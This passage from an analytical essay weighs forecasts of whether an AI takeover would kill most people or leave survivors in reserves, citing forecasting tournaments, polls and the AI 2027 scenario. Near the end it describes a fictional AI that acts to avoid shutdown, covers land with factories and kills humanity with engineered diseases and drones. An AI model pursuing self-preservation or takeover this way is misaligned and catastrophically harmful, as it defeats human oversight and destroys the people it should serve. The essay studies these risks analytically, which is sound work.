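| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

These estimates are not comparable with Greenblatt's, because they include the chance that no takeover happens. Superforecasters rated extinction about a fifth as likely as a catastrophe, and AI experts rated it a quarter as likely. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the ratios suggest that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave more than 5,000 survivors.

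Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that it is hard to reduce the human population below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction, since even a terrible pandemic might miss some islands and isolated tribes. It suggests that participants considered AI the most likely cause of extinction because an AI could hunt down survivors. Under this threshold, the tournament would also count it as extinction if an AI kept 4,000 people in a reserve and let everyone else die.

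Many participants doubted that an AI would hunt down people in remote places. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and around ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to exterminate people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons, because neither would threaten it.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page from AISafety.info, replies that people who pose no threat to the AI would still be exposed to the side effects of its actions. The effects of an industry that keeps doubling would not stay within a limited radius, as those of a nuclear explosion do. The AI could cover the ground with power stations, heat the planet, or cool it to make computing more efficient. Some of the forecasters had raised similar possibilities, including one team that imagined an AI removing oxygen from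 the air to stop metal from corroding.

This reply is convincing if the AI keeps expanding and doesn't care about people, but the forecasters have the better argument if it stops early. People might then live only in deserts, jungles and small islands, as if the AI had driven them into regions it didn't want, even though it hadn't moved anyone. But the Sahara would be a poor refuge if the AI wanted solar power.

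One team came closer to describing confinement, writing that if AIs got involved in human affairs, they would probably want "to control and not destroy", because people could be a resource. This would protect people only while they were useful, as with the South African homelands.

In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within a thousand years. The median was 30 percent among participants sceptical of AI risk and 40 percent among those concerned about it. These outcomes would include people being miserable in shelters or at home, but might not include people being moved to comfortable shelters.

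### A poll that mentions space stations and bunkers

*Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes confinement more explicitly. It asked people to pick the mildest outcome that they would still call doom. In three of the options, the AI:

- keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever
- shelters about a thousand people in a bunker while its expansion overheats Earth, after which they repopulate the planet
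- freezes people and revives them once Earth has recovered

The poll measures what people mean by "doom", not how likely they think each outcome is. Only 21 people answered it, and about 80 percent did not consider disempowerment by itself to be doom. In separate polls, the median estimate was 15 percent both for a catastrophe with mass loss of life (12 responses) and for disempowerment without such a catastrophe (at most 7 responses). No option describes an AI that moves everyone and keeps them all alive.

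A commenter objects that most of these in-between outcomes are unstable, because people who are powerless, useless and in the way end up dead. That is a good reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would keep people in a bunker for long. But if an AI wants people alive, its power makes the arrangement more stable, since nobody else can end it.

### What the numbers are worth

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He also thinks most of his readers should act the same way whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people, since it would be terrible either way.

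*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that probabilities of AI extinction are guesses, because forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a tested theory to base them on. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and the record of smaller impacts. In the tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a 12 percent chance of extinction by 2100, at least a hundred times the figure from a superforecaster at the 25th percentile. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument, despite prizes for persuasive reasoning.

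According to the essay, track records also can't show who is right about very rare events. Even after millions of forecasts, someone who never gives a probability below 1 percent can look as good as someone who correctly says one in a million. This matters less for Greenblatt's figures, which are mostly between 5 and 85 percent, but he has no past takeovers to check them against. Splitting the survivors into those at home and those in shelters would require another guess. The calculation is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter, for example by removing trade.

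### The race ending of *AI 2027*

A written scenario describes one sequence of events in detail without showing how likely it is. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025. It has two endings, and in one the United States and China race to build superintelligence. According to the scenario's summary, people in AI 2027 willingly give autonomy to AIs that seem aligned.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes a passage from the AI 2027 scenario about an AI called Consensus-1. For about three months, the AI builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030 it finds them too much of an impediment, so it infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones to kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains. Buterin doubts this would be so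 easy if people also had powerful AI to defend themselves.

The AI's motives come from an earlier system, Agent-4. It is driven to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It gives human preferences almost no weight, much as most people treat the preferences of insects. AI 2027 says that the goals of such an AI are very uncertain, and that these are one possibility, chosen to be concrete.

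With these motives, the plot fits the inequality used earlier. While there is still open prairie, the AI gains little by clearing people off their land, so it leaves them alone. Once the prairie runs out, the gain is large, and the authors assume that killing people takes fewer resources than moving them. Greenblatt notes that the killing hardly affects whether the takeover succeeds, so in his terms these are mostly deaths from industrial expansion.

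Consensus-1 takes the emptiest land first, so people keep their cities for three months while factories fill the surrounding countryside. This also counts against the guess that the AI would push people into regions it finds less desirable.

Nobody appears to have written an equally detailed scenario in which an AI moves people to reserves, but *AI 2027* would need only one change to become one. If Consensus-1 had cared slightly about human survival, it could have spent those three months building shelters and used the robots that scan the dead in the published story to collect people.
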